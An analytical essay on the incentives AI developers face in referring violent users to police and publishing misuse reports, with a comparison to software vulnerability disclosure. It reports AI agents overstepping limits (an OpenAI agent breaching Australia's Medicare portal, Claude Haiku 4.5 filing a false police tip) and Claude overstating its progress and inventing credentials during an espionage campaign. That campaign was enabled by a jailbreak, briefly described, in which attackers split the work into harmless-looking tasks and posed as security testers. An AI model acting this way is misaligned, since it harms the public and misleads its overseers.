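Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the company has its own reason to avoid referring threats to the police. He told the New York Times that a referral forces a developer to reveal "how their product is potentially exacerbating the threat environment". The article, carried by The Star as *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), paraphrased him as calling the company reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology. He also argues that police, not OpenAI's staff or executives, should decide whether a threat is credible, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026).

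If Marple is right, developers face the same incentive with a private referral as with a public misuse report, although fewer people see a referral. His account deserves some weight because he did this work, but he was on the team in 2024, so he may have no direct knowledge of the June 2025 decision. He also now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks and favours mandatory reporting of violent threats.

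A later case suggests that a developer may be able to make a referral without exposing much about its own model. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that, according to the man's lawyer, OpenAI handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A defence lawyer has an obvious interest in saying this, and police could ask for the replies later. Still, if developers can leave their model's replies out of a referral, they have less to fear from making one.

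OpenAI, however, told the Times that it was cautious about reporting users because some reports turn out to be unfounded and a police interrogation can be very distressing. O'Leary's letter also stressed the privacy of the vast majority of users, who have done nothing wrong.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and the developer correctly reports 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the other users, the police would receive about 1,090 reports, and roughly 1,000 of them would concern people who were not planning an attack. Those people can face severe consequences. The Brazilian man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet.

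Fear of embarrassment and concern about false alarms would both lead a developer to refer few users, so we cannot tell from the low number of referrals in 2025 which mattered more. A better test would compare cases where ChatGPT refused to help with cases where it helped, among threats of similar seriousness. A developer worried only about false alarms would refer both groups equally often, while one protecting its image would refer more of the users ChatGPT had refused. Only OpenAI has the records to run this comparison.

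The reviewers may simply be overwhelmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. The workload does not explain the Tumbler Ridge decision, since staff saw the account eight months before the attack, but it may explain why developers stayed silent in other cases.

### What changed in OpenAI's referrals

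OpenAI still refers users to the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, the same threshold it used in June 2025, but it has changed the evidence it requires. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will act. A small share of flagged cases goes to a deeper investigation that scores the risk, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the April post for giving little detail about how the system works.

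On 30 October OpenAI reported that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. It had good reason to publish the figure, because it was defending itself against dozens of suits over a missed referral. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge, though the looser criteria make it likely.

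At least one referral seems to have worked as intended. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which alerted local police. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he owned no guns, so it is unclear whether he would have carried out the plan.

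OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples of violent users. The examples would begin to fill the largest gap in its published cases. But the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, and it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits give developers a much stronger reason to refer users to the police than to publish reports of misuse. The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not call the police in June 2025, and a public report about an anonymous Canadian teenager would not have helped them. A developer could respond by referring many more users and publishing nothing. OpenAI's promised report goes further than the lawsuits require, perhaps because ministers had asked for visible action and O'Leary had offered more transparency about referrals.

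### Two late reports of model misbehaviour

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involve model misbehaviour, not misuse, but they help to show how officials react to delay.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

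The Philadelphia police objected to the delay, while the Australian prime minister objected to the incident as a whole, so the Philadelphia case is better evidence that reporting late itself harms a developer. A false tip that nobody acted on would probably have been a minor embarrassment if Anthropic had reported it the same week. The Australian government would have been angry that an agent broke into a health data portal even if OpenAI had reported it the next morning, so it is hard to say how much the three months of silence added.

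The two-month Philadelphia delay also involved both slow detection and slow reporting. Anthropic could not report the tip before noticing it, so part of that time reflects weak monitoring rather than a decision to keep quiet. When officials criticise both failures, they give developers a reason to look harder for problems, which a penalty for concealment alone would not do.

Prompt disclosure does not guarantee gentler treatment. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though the attack became public within weeks. That attack was more serious than a false tip, so comparing the two cases provides little evidence about whether disclosing quickly helps.

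### The silences that nobody sees

All these cases became public because something went wrong. If a developer decides not to report a user who then hurts no one, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. The public cases therefore make silence look more damaging to developers than it usually is.

The Florida State University lawsuit offers a rare look at the other cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders chose not to report most of the ten or so users whom staff discussed in summer 2025. If this is true, most of those decisions have had no publicly known consequences for OpenAI. The average cost could still be high, since a single attack has led to 38 lawsuits. But an executive who judged the policy by how each case turned out would have seen it succeed repeatedly before it failed, and might have wrongly concluded that staying silent was safe.

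The public hears mainly about referrals that succeeded and decisions not to refer that went badly, which makes reporting users to the police look like a better policy than it may be. OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots with links to two news stories about suspects, but it has not disclosed how many of the 200 referrals led police to someone harmless. To correct this bias, a developer would have to publish how many users it considered referring but did not, and how many of its referrals the police closed without finding a threat.

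## How have officials, experts and investors treated developers that published?

Members of Congress mostly thanked Anthropic for its November 2025 misuse report, while many security researchers dismissed it as marketing. The September 2026 report produced more alarming headlines, but some experts relied on it for their own work. No government appears to have punished the company for what it disclosed in either report, and its shares have not traded long enough to show what investors think.

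### A friendly hearing with awkward questions

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Thirteen days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Axios first reported the request in *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

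The letter, signed by three Republican chairmen, was friendly to Anthropic. It recognised "the central role Anthropic plays in detecting and disrupting this activity". The chairmen also wrote that the campaign showed what state hackers could do even when AI companies have strong safeguards and respond quickly. CyberScoop reported that the letter commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. Strictly, the chairmen credited the company with catching the hackers, but they might never have known about that if it hadn't disclosed the campaign.

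Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to a House Homeland Security hearing. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), records him telling members that Anthropic published its report because it values transparency and thinks the whole industry should practise it. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, thanked the company for the report and called it an inflection point. Members concentrated on the report even though the hearing also covered quantum computing and the cloud, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

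Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was grateful too, but asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham replied that the hackers had hidden their location, split the work into tasks that looked harmless and convinced Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Magaziner thought a request to find weaknesses in a network should raise an immediate flag, and asked whether the country needed baseline standards for safeguards. Anthropic faced the question about detection time because it had disclosed the attack, and in the same five minutes Magaziner did not ask the witness from Google how quickly his company detects misuse.

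The hearing also gave Anthropic a chance to argue for a policy it already wanted. Two weeks earlier, Chhabra (2025) had told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up in AI. Graham told the House that Chinese developers with similar computing power could train models at least as good at hacking as American ones. Magaziner cited the espionage campaign when he attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The report therefore gave members of Congress a vivid argument for restrictions that would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

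Publishing misuse reports did less for Anthropic's access to government agencies. In his witness disclosure form, Graham (2025) listed unpaid, voluntary agreements that let the American and British AI institutes test the company's models before release. Anthropic signed the American agreement in August 2024, before it had published any misuse reports.

### Why security researchers wanted more detail

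Some of the harshest criticism came from the people threat reports are meant to help. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise and described techniques that existing tools could already detect. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted him alongside Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, where the model had failed and how often people had to step in.

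The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected more complaints about Anthropic's report. One consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". A researcher who goes by djnn listed what threat reports normally provide, such as web domains, file signatures and the names of the attackers' tools, and found none of these in the report. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

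Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This reasonably answers the complaint that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, at least for the defenders who received the indicators. A small company that did not receive them still could not check its own network. Outside researchers also still could not verify the report, which was djnn's other complaint.

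The lack of confirmation in the first few days was not strong evidence against Anthropic. As SC Media pointed out, victims may need to finish their own investigations before commenting, and governments coordinate carefully before publicly blaming another state.

Critics also doubted Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Klein told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and that the hackers reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next step. He thought that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. A month later, Graham gave Congress a more dramatic description, calling the campaign "largely autonomous". Both descriptions can be true, because the percentage depends on whether one counts the preparation.

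By then, AI could already plausibly do this much. Another witness at the hearing, the investor Michael Coates, cited new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers at finding weaknesses in a live network.

The complaints may have improved later reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators in many of its cases, although it covered different investigations and the company might have included them anyway. But a developer that had caught the same hackers and published nothing would have avoided the complaints about missing details, because researchers would have had no report to criticise.

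### Was the report marketing or lobbying?

The suspicion that the report was marketing is understandable, because Anthropic sells Claude partly for its programming skill and the report described Claude doing skilled technical work at great speed. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its progress and invented login credentials that did not work, which it would probably have left out of an advertisement.

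After Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's report by calling for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company promotes because they will hurt its competitors. LeCun argued that Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

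The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported LeCun's criticism alongside a similar accusation from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. But Sacks made his accusation on 14 October, a month before Anthropic published its report, in reply to a post by one of the company's founders (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Disclosing this case therefore did not cause the administration's distrust of Anthropic, though that distrust may have made officials less willing to believe the report.

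LeCun had a stake in the debate, since Meta had released many open models. His charge was also about both Anthropic's motives and the evidence, and these are separate issues because Anthropic could want regulation and still have described the attack accurately. Detailed evidence would help to settle whether it did, so a developer suspected of lobbying has an extra reason to publish it.

A few people concluded that Anthropic had admitted to selling a dangerous product. One commenter on Schneier's blog post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) argued that Anthropic was responsible for the damage and thanked it for its "confession". One blog comment is very weak evidence of public opinion, but a plaintiff's lawyer might make the same argument.

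### Alarming headlines in September 2026

Anthropic seems to have prepared the press carefully for its next large report. Axios and the Washington Examiner both time-stamped their stories at 17:00 UTC on 10 September, which suggests reporters had seen the findings early under an embargo. Klein also commented to Axios and the New York Times, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

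The headlines still linked Claude to the misuse. Axios titled its story *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026). Two days later, *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) listed five ways people had exploited Claude for war, spying and repression. Anthropic also got some credit. Basu described AI developers as unlikely intelligence agencies with an extraordinary view of emerging threats. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) relayed the company's statement that no other developer had yet published evidence of such misuse.

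The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run largely by AI, compared nine outlets' coverage of an Anthropic threat report in *Anthropic's Threat Report Was Opened to a Different Page Almost Every Time* (2026). It found that six of the nine headlines described somebody exploiting, abusing or using Claude, while two wire stories led with Anthropic blocking the activity. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer that reports stopping misuse should expect most readers to hear about the misuse first.

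Developers have little control over how others summarize their disclosures, and some headlines also went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* added that the rebels had used Claude to build hypersonic missiles. Anthropic had described a group in northern Yemen that was writing software for several weapons, including a missile variant with a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group test-fired a much simpler guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic also never used the word "Houthi", as Shalev (2026) noted in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*.

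Lawmakers were unusually worried about AI that week. Basu reported that a bipartisan group in the House wanted to cancel the recess until Congress acted, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Both were mainly responding to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which had dominated the news for days, so their reactions are weak evidence of the misuse report's effect. On 12 September Amodei also called for AI companies to slow the pace of progress. Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of publishing misuse cases to support its politics could point to the timing.

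Some experts used Anthropic's report as evidence and asked for more disclosure. In October, three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying on dissidents, wrote a commentary about governments that pursue their critics abroad. Every case they discussed came from Anthropic's report, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They urged AI companies to do more to detect and refuse such work, disclose cases, notify the people targeted, and preserve evidence. Notification could alert dissidents who do not know that a government has used Claude to find them.

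These demands would cost Anthropic money, but they are a better sign for its reputation than the complaints of the previous November, because the researchers trusted the report enough to build an argument on it. The trade press was gentler too. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarised the findings without quoting a critic, whereas the outlet had given space to several ten months earlier.

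### Why OpenAI attracted less attention

OpenAI published a misuse report in October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed its espionage case, and drew much milder criticism than Anthropic did. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* quoted the head of a deepfake detection company. He thought safeguards inside a model were not enough, because banned users move to another developer's model, and he recommended the kind of detection his company sells.

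OpenAI's report also had a political message, presenting the company's work against misuse as part of building "democratic AI" and citing its own submission to the White House on AI policy. But OpenAI made smaller claims than Anthropic, finding no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. It also matched the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which The Stack gave as an example of what Anthropic had left out.

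The security expert Bruce Schneier also responded calmly to an earlier OpenAI report, from June 2025. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, valued such reports for showing how criminals and governments use AI. He expected this visibility to end within a year or so, once attackers ran models on their own computers.

The comparison suggests that researchers object to dramatic claims with little supporting detail more than to disclosure itself. But dramatic claims also attract attention. The House committee stressed that Anthropic had described the first documented attack of its kind, and it might not have invited the company if the report had been more cautious. A developer that wants influence in Washington therefore has some reason to write the kind of report that security researchers dislike.

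Some of the gains and losses that followed the three reports would probably have happened without them.

| Report | Gain or loss | Source | Did the report cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov 2025 | Gain: public thanks from a subcommittee chairman | House Homeland Security Committee | Yes |
| | Gain: a new argument for limits on chip sales | House Homeland Security Committee | Partly; Anthropic already wanted the limits |
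| | Gain: access to government AI institutes | Graham | No; the American agreement is older |
| | Loss: questions in Congress about slow detection | House Homeland Security Committee | Yes |
| | Loss: a senator's call for regulation | The Decoder | Yes, but the rules would bind competitors too |
| | Loss: respect among some security researchers | The Stack | Yes, mainly through missing detail |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Gain: experts rely on its cases | *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* | Yes |
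| | Loss: headlines linking Claude to weapons | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
| | Loss: pressure for new laws | Basu | Mostly no; extinction warnings came first |
| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Gain: favourable comparison with Anthropic | The Stack | Yes |
| | Loss: doubt that its safeguards are enough | IT Brew | Partly; it applies to every developer |

### When the publisher is also the victim

Developers have received much stronger government support for their reports on distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic said it had identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the three developers, DeepSeek,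 Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic wanted other companies to check their logs. It also called for rapid, coordinated action that included policymakers, Computer Weekly reported. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI made its own case against DeepSeek and warned about how much electricity capacity China was building, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

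The government's position then moved towards that of the developers:

- In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of an industrial-scale campaign that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International.
- In July, after a strong new model from Moonshot alarmed Washington, Kratsios and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation "stealing" and indicated that they wanted to retaliate, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.
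- In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies. Anthropic had named three of them in February.

China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. The next day, Anthropic published its longer report, which named seven developers.

Anthropic's September report did not cause the advisory, which came earlier. The February report may have contributed to it, since three of the names match and the agencies described a similar method. But intelligence agencies have their own sources, and OpenAI had also complained to Congress. The agencies could also have influenced Anthropic, which shares intelligence with authorities and may have known the advisory was coming.

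An analysis in Just Security relied on Anthropic's figures and treated OpenAI's disclosure to a House committee as corroboration. The two companies have separate data, so their agreement provides some corroboration, but less than a neutral party's would, because both compete with the same Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them.

Publishing about distillation has some drawbacks for developers. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft, since AI companies have trained on other people's work without permission. Just Security noted that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, which makes Anthropic's defences look weak. But these drawbacks are small next to the possible benefits, because the developer is the main victim, so hardly anyone else can sue over the harm, and any government action would fall on its competitors.

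A developer therefore has a commercial reason to publish distillation cases early, with names and figures, as Anthropic did. The public also gains something from these reports, but their number and detail are poor evidence that a developer would be equally open about misuse that hurt somebody else.

### Has disclosed misuse led to restrictions on a developer?

A developer would have a strong reason to stop publishing if a government used its reports to restrict its products. The most important case to check began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

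Nobody has established that the department relied on misuse that Anthropic had disclosed, and the published cases make it unlikely. Anthropic's most capable models at the time were presumably in its Fable and Mythos classes. In September, Anthropic said that only one of its misuse cases since December 2025, a case of distillation, had involved those classes. The cases it published in 2025 involved even older models. If officials were worried about misuse of the withdrawn models, they probably had in mind possible misuse or something they had learned privately.

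Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the administration has disclosed little about how it makes such decisions. In early November it was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The secrecy could itself discourage disclosure, because a cautious executive who does not know why the government acted may decide to disclose less.

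Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the government itself may do with Claude, not what criminals or foreign spies do with it. The company wanted its contract to require a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a lethal strike, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026).

These disputes also limit what a developer can expect to gain from publishing, because goodwill from a congressional committee does not protect a company from an administration that distrusts it for other reasons. Ogles thanked Anthropic in December 2025, and six months later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models off the market.

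### What can customers and share prices tell us?

The reactions so far come from politicians, journalists and security specialists, few of whom were deciding whether to buy Claude. A customer such as a bank might trust a developer more after reading how it catches criminals, or might worry that the developer's staff can read its conversations. Sales figures would not separate these effects, because demand for AI has grown so quickly for other reasons. Researchers could better test the effects by showing a misuse report to a random half of a group of potential buyers, then asking everyone which developer they trusted and would pay for.

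Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Chhabra cited, to roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The company published both of its best-known misuse reports between those dates. The reports clearly did not prevent this rise, but it might have been slightly larger or smaller without them.

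Economists would normally look for such an effect with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the whole market, then measure how far it departs from that pattern when some news comes out:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. Suppose β is 1.5 and α is zero. If the market falls by 1% on the day of a misuse report, the share should fall by 1.5%. If the share falls by 4% instead, the abnormal return is −2.5%.

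Researchers often estimate α and β from 120 to 250 trading days before the news. By 4 December 2026, Anthropic had traded for 11 days, which gives only ten close-to-close daily returns. Those days were also unusually turbulent. The shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week and then climbed to about 45% above it, according to two Fortune articles from December. The more basic problem is that both reports came out before Anthropic had a share price.

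The next report alone will not show how investors react to disclosure. Suppose the share's daily return typically varies by 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the market. Researchers could confidently distinguish an abnormal return from that ordinary variation only if it were at least about 10%. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is $175 billion, far more than a misuse report is likely to add or remove. Even if the typical variation settled at 2 points, one report would have to change the valuation by about $70 billion to be detectable.

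Averaging over 25 reports would shrink the noise by a factor of five, so researchers could detect an average effect of about 0.8%, or $14 billion. They would still have to exclude reports that came out alongside other big news. That would rule out the September 2026 report, because the agencies' advisory, the extinction warnings and Amodei's call to slow down all came in the same week. Google and Microsoft have decades of share prices, but AI misuse has only a small influence on those prices, so the effects of their reports would probably be even harder to detect.

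## What did publishing software vulnerabilities do to vendors' incentives?

Publishing software flaws gave vendors a reason to fix them quickly, and over about two decades it became routine for vendors to admit them. The pressure came mostly from outside researchers, who could publish a flaw whether or not the vendor agreed. AI developers who find misuse rarely face an outsider who could publish it without their agreement, so the software precedent applies only partly.

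### How deadlines replaced open-ended secrecy

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of flaws to vendors since 1988. In its early years it generally published a flaw only once a fix existed, so a vendor could delay publication by delaying the fix. Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure, which means publishing every detail at once. Many used Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Customers could then protect themselves and demand a fix, but criminals got the information at the same time.

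Some vendors responded to disclosure with lawsuits or threats to sue. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened to sue a group of researchers over a published flaw in its Tru64 operating system, then backed down within days. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop a researcher, Michael Lynn, from repeating a conference talk about weaknesses in its routers. Such threats probably discouraged people from reporting flaws to vendors, since it was safer to post them anonymously.

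By then, CERT/CC had taken a middle position. In October 2000, it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no patch (CERT/CC 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this deadline, though CERT/CC may publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw.

Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014, looks for flaws in Google's own products and other companies'. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose when flaws were published for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw. Most people call this policy coordinated vulnerability disclosure, although Project Zero uses that term only for the older arrangement without a deadline.

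### One disclosure, step by step

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of pending cases, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026. Under the team's policy, the case should run as follows:

1. On 30 October, Project Zero sends Apple a full technical description and tells it about the deadline.
2. Within about a week, it publishes Apple's name, the product and the dates, but no technical details.
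3. If Apple releases a fix on, say, 15 December, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, on 14 January. Users have that month to install the update.
4. If Apple has no fix by 28 January, the details become public that day. Apple can get up to 14 more days only by committing to release a fix within them.

If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, Apple would have seven days to fix it. If Apple refused to fix the flaw or denied that it was one, Project Zero would publish the details along with its own assessment of Apple's response.

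A vendor cannot delay publication by ignoring the report. CERT/CC typically counts its 45 days before publication from the first attempt to contact the vendor, and its *Disclosure Timing* lists silence, bad faith and denial among the reasons to publish early.

The vendor can no longer stop the news from coming out, so it acts to have a fix ready by then. In the earlier disclosure model, the probability that the case becomes public anyway (q) rises to nearly 1, on a date the vendor knows in advance. The 30 days after a fix are a further reward for meeting the deadline. A vendor that releases a patch on day 89 gets another month before the details appear, while one that misses the deadline gets no extra time.

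In July 2025, Project Zero added the early notice in step 2. Willis (2025), who announced it for the team, wanted to shorten the delay between one company fixing a flaw and the next company using the fix. For example, after a chip maker repairs its driver, people remain exposed until phone makers include the repair in their own updates. Phone makers who see the notice know to ask about the repair, and the public can see how long the whole process takes.

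In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but was concerned that a notice that doesn't indicate a vulnerability's severity could cause needless alarm. He was also concerned that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in a competitor's products.

### Do deadlines and publicity speed up fixes?

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. It began offering a 14-day extension in February 2015, and from then on vendors fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

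These figures fit the theory that deadlines work, but they have no control group, and vendors were also getting better at security for other reasons over the same years. Google is also more powerful than most organizations that report flaws, and Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

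*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, mostly from the early 2000s, to estimate how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret, it would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having released one. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

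Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed. The second result suggests that the publisher matters. A warning from a respected centre reaches more customers than a post by an unknown researcher and is harder for the vendor to dismiss.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the same data and found that public flaws went unpatched longer than those only the vendor knew about, which seems to contradict the main finding. One likely explanation is that finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate is more credible than the raw comparison. But they could not adjust for everything that might lead a finder to publish, such as a vendor's reputation for ignoring email, so the true effect could be larger or smaller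 than they estimated.

### What did publication cost vendors and users?

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) ran an event study of 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed vendors. This kind of study is not yet possible for AI misuse. On average, a vendor's shares fell about 0.6% relative to the market. The fall was larger for severe flaws, for vendors that were small or had strong competitors, and when no patch was available at the time of the announcement.

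The result about patches helps explain why vendors accepted deadlines. Publication hurt them less if they had a fix ready, so they benefited from 45 or 90 days of private warning. The size of the loss is a less useful guide today. Telang and Wattal took many of their cases from newspapers, which favour dramatic flaws, and investors have since seen so many announcements that most probably have no visible effect on a share price. If a misuse report had the same 0.6% effect on Anthropic, shareholders would lose about $10 billion at the company's first-day valuation.

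Users worry instead that publication helps attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham tested this in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. Immediate publication brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because attacks on these flaws also ended sooner. The two researchers inferred in LSE Business Review that defenders had put protections in place faster and that attackers had therefore moved on to other flaws.

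Firms that pay for intrusion detection are probably better defended than most, so a small business or a home user might suffer the early attacks without benefiting from the quick response. Mitra and Ransbotham raise a similar concern about poorer and less sophisticated groups.

Another study from the period, using records from 11 million computers, found that attacks on a flaw could increase by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012). This is compatible with Mitra and Ransbotham's result, because they compared early publication with later publication, while this study compared attacks before and after publication. Almost any flaw attracts more attackers once it is public, but delaying publication may only postpone the attacks.

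Secrecy also protects users less than it appears to. In the study of 11 million computers, attackers had used 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before anybody disclosed them. *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops*, by the security company GreyNoise, used the company's own sensors to count 104 surges of suspicious activity aimed at network equipment over 103 days. After 68 of these surges, the equipment's maker disclosed a flaw, with a median gap of 11 days. GreyNoise sells early warnings of this kind. Some of the matches must be coincidence because large vendors disclose flaws so often, but the company says its statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the whole pattern.

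### How admitting flaws became routine

Deadlines made it hard for vendors to hide flaws. Three other changes made it cheaper to admit them.

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a flaw privately. Netscape offered one in 1995, Google began paying for flaws in its web services in 2010, and Microsoft, which had long refused to pay, started in 2013. A vendor that offers a bounty has asked for reports, so it cannot easily treat the people who send them as enemies. The finder gets money and usually public credit. But a bounty's terms can forbid the finder to publish, and a vendor that can keep a report secret indefinitely is under little pressure to fix the flaw.

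Standard numbering also helped make disclosure routine. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, launched the CVE list in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw a number, so that everybody could refer to it the same way. Hundreds of organisations, including most large software vendors, can now issue these numbers for flaws in their own products. A vendor that does so writes the first official description and can publish it alongside the patch. Engineers then fill in the announcement as a monthly form, and executives no longer have to approve it as an admission of fault.

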